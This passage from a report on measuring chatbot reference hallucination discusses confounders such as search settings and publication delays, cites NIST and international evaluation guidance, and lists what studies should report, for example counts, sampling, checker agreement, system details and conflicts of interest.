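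Whether search was on also affects the figure, but predicts it poorly by itself. The link study describes a 2024 test by Aljamaan and colleagues that scored medical chatbots from 0 to 11 for reference hallucination. Elicit, which retrieves research papers, scored 1. Bing could search the web but scored 11, the same as ChatGPT 3.5. A study therefore needs to record whether the product actually searched for each answer.

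Chelli and colleagues tested versions from July 2023, but their paper did not appear until May 2024. By then Google had renamed Bard, which had the study's worst result, as Gemini. Delays also affect later checks of the citations, because dead links raise the apparent error rate and recent papers added to databases lower it.

### What a study should report

NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for testing AI as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies, has since published its own advice. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgments on a representative sample. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that almost all evaluations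 include confidence intervals, and that evaluators describe the method, the exact system, the limitations and any conflicts of interest.

For a figure about references or articles to be reusable, a study needs to give at least the following:

- **Counts:** how many items failed, out of how many, with separate totals for each kind of failure.
- **Sample:** how the researchers chose the topics, how many prompts they used and how many items came from each, with an interval that allows for this grouping.
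- **Rules:** what made an item fabricated, unsupported or false, and what evidence the checkers used.
- **Checkers:** who or what checked the items, how often two people agreed, and, for a program, the share of errors it caught and of good items it wrongly flagged.
- **Unresolved items:** how many sources the checkers couldn't open or find, and how they counted them.
- **System:** the model version, free or paid access, search setting, exact prompts and dates of the test.
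- **Interests:** any connection between the researchers and the company whose product they tested.

Separate counts are useful because they let readers choose their own definition of hallucination. In the neurocritical care study, 165 of the 300 references (55.0 percent) had some inaccuracy, which the researchers called the hallucination rate, and 85 (28.3 percent) matched no existing publication, which they called the fabrication rate. A reader who uses "hallucination" only for invented works can use the 28.3 percent figure.
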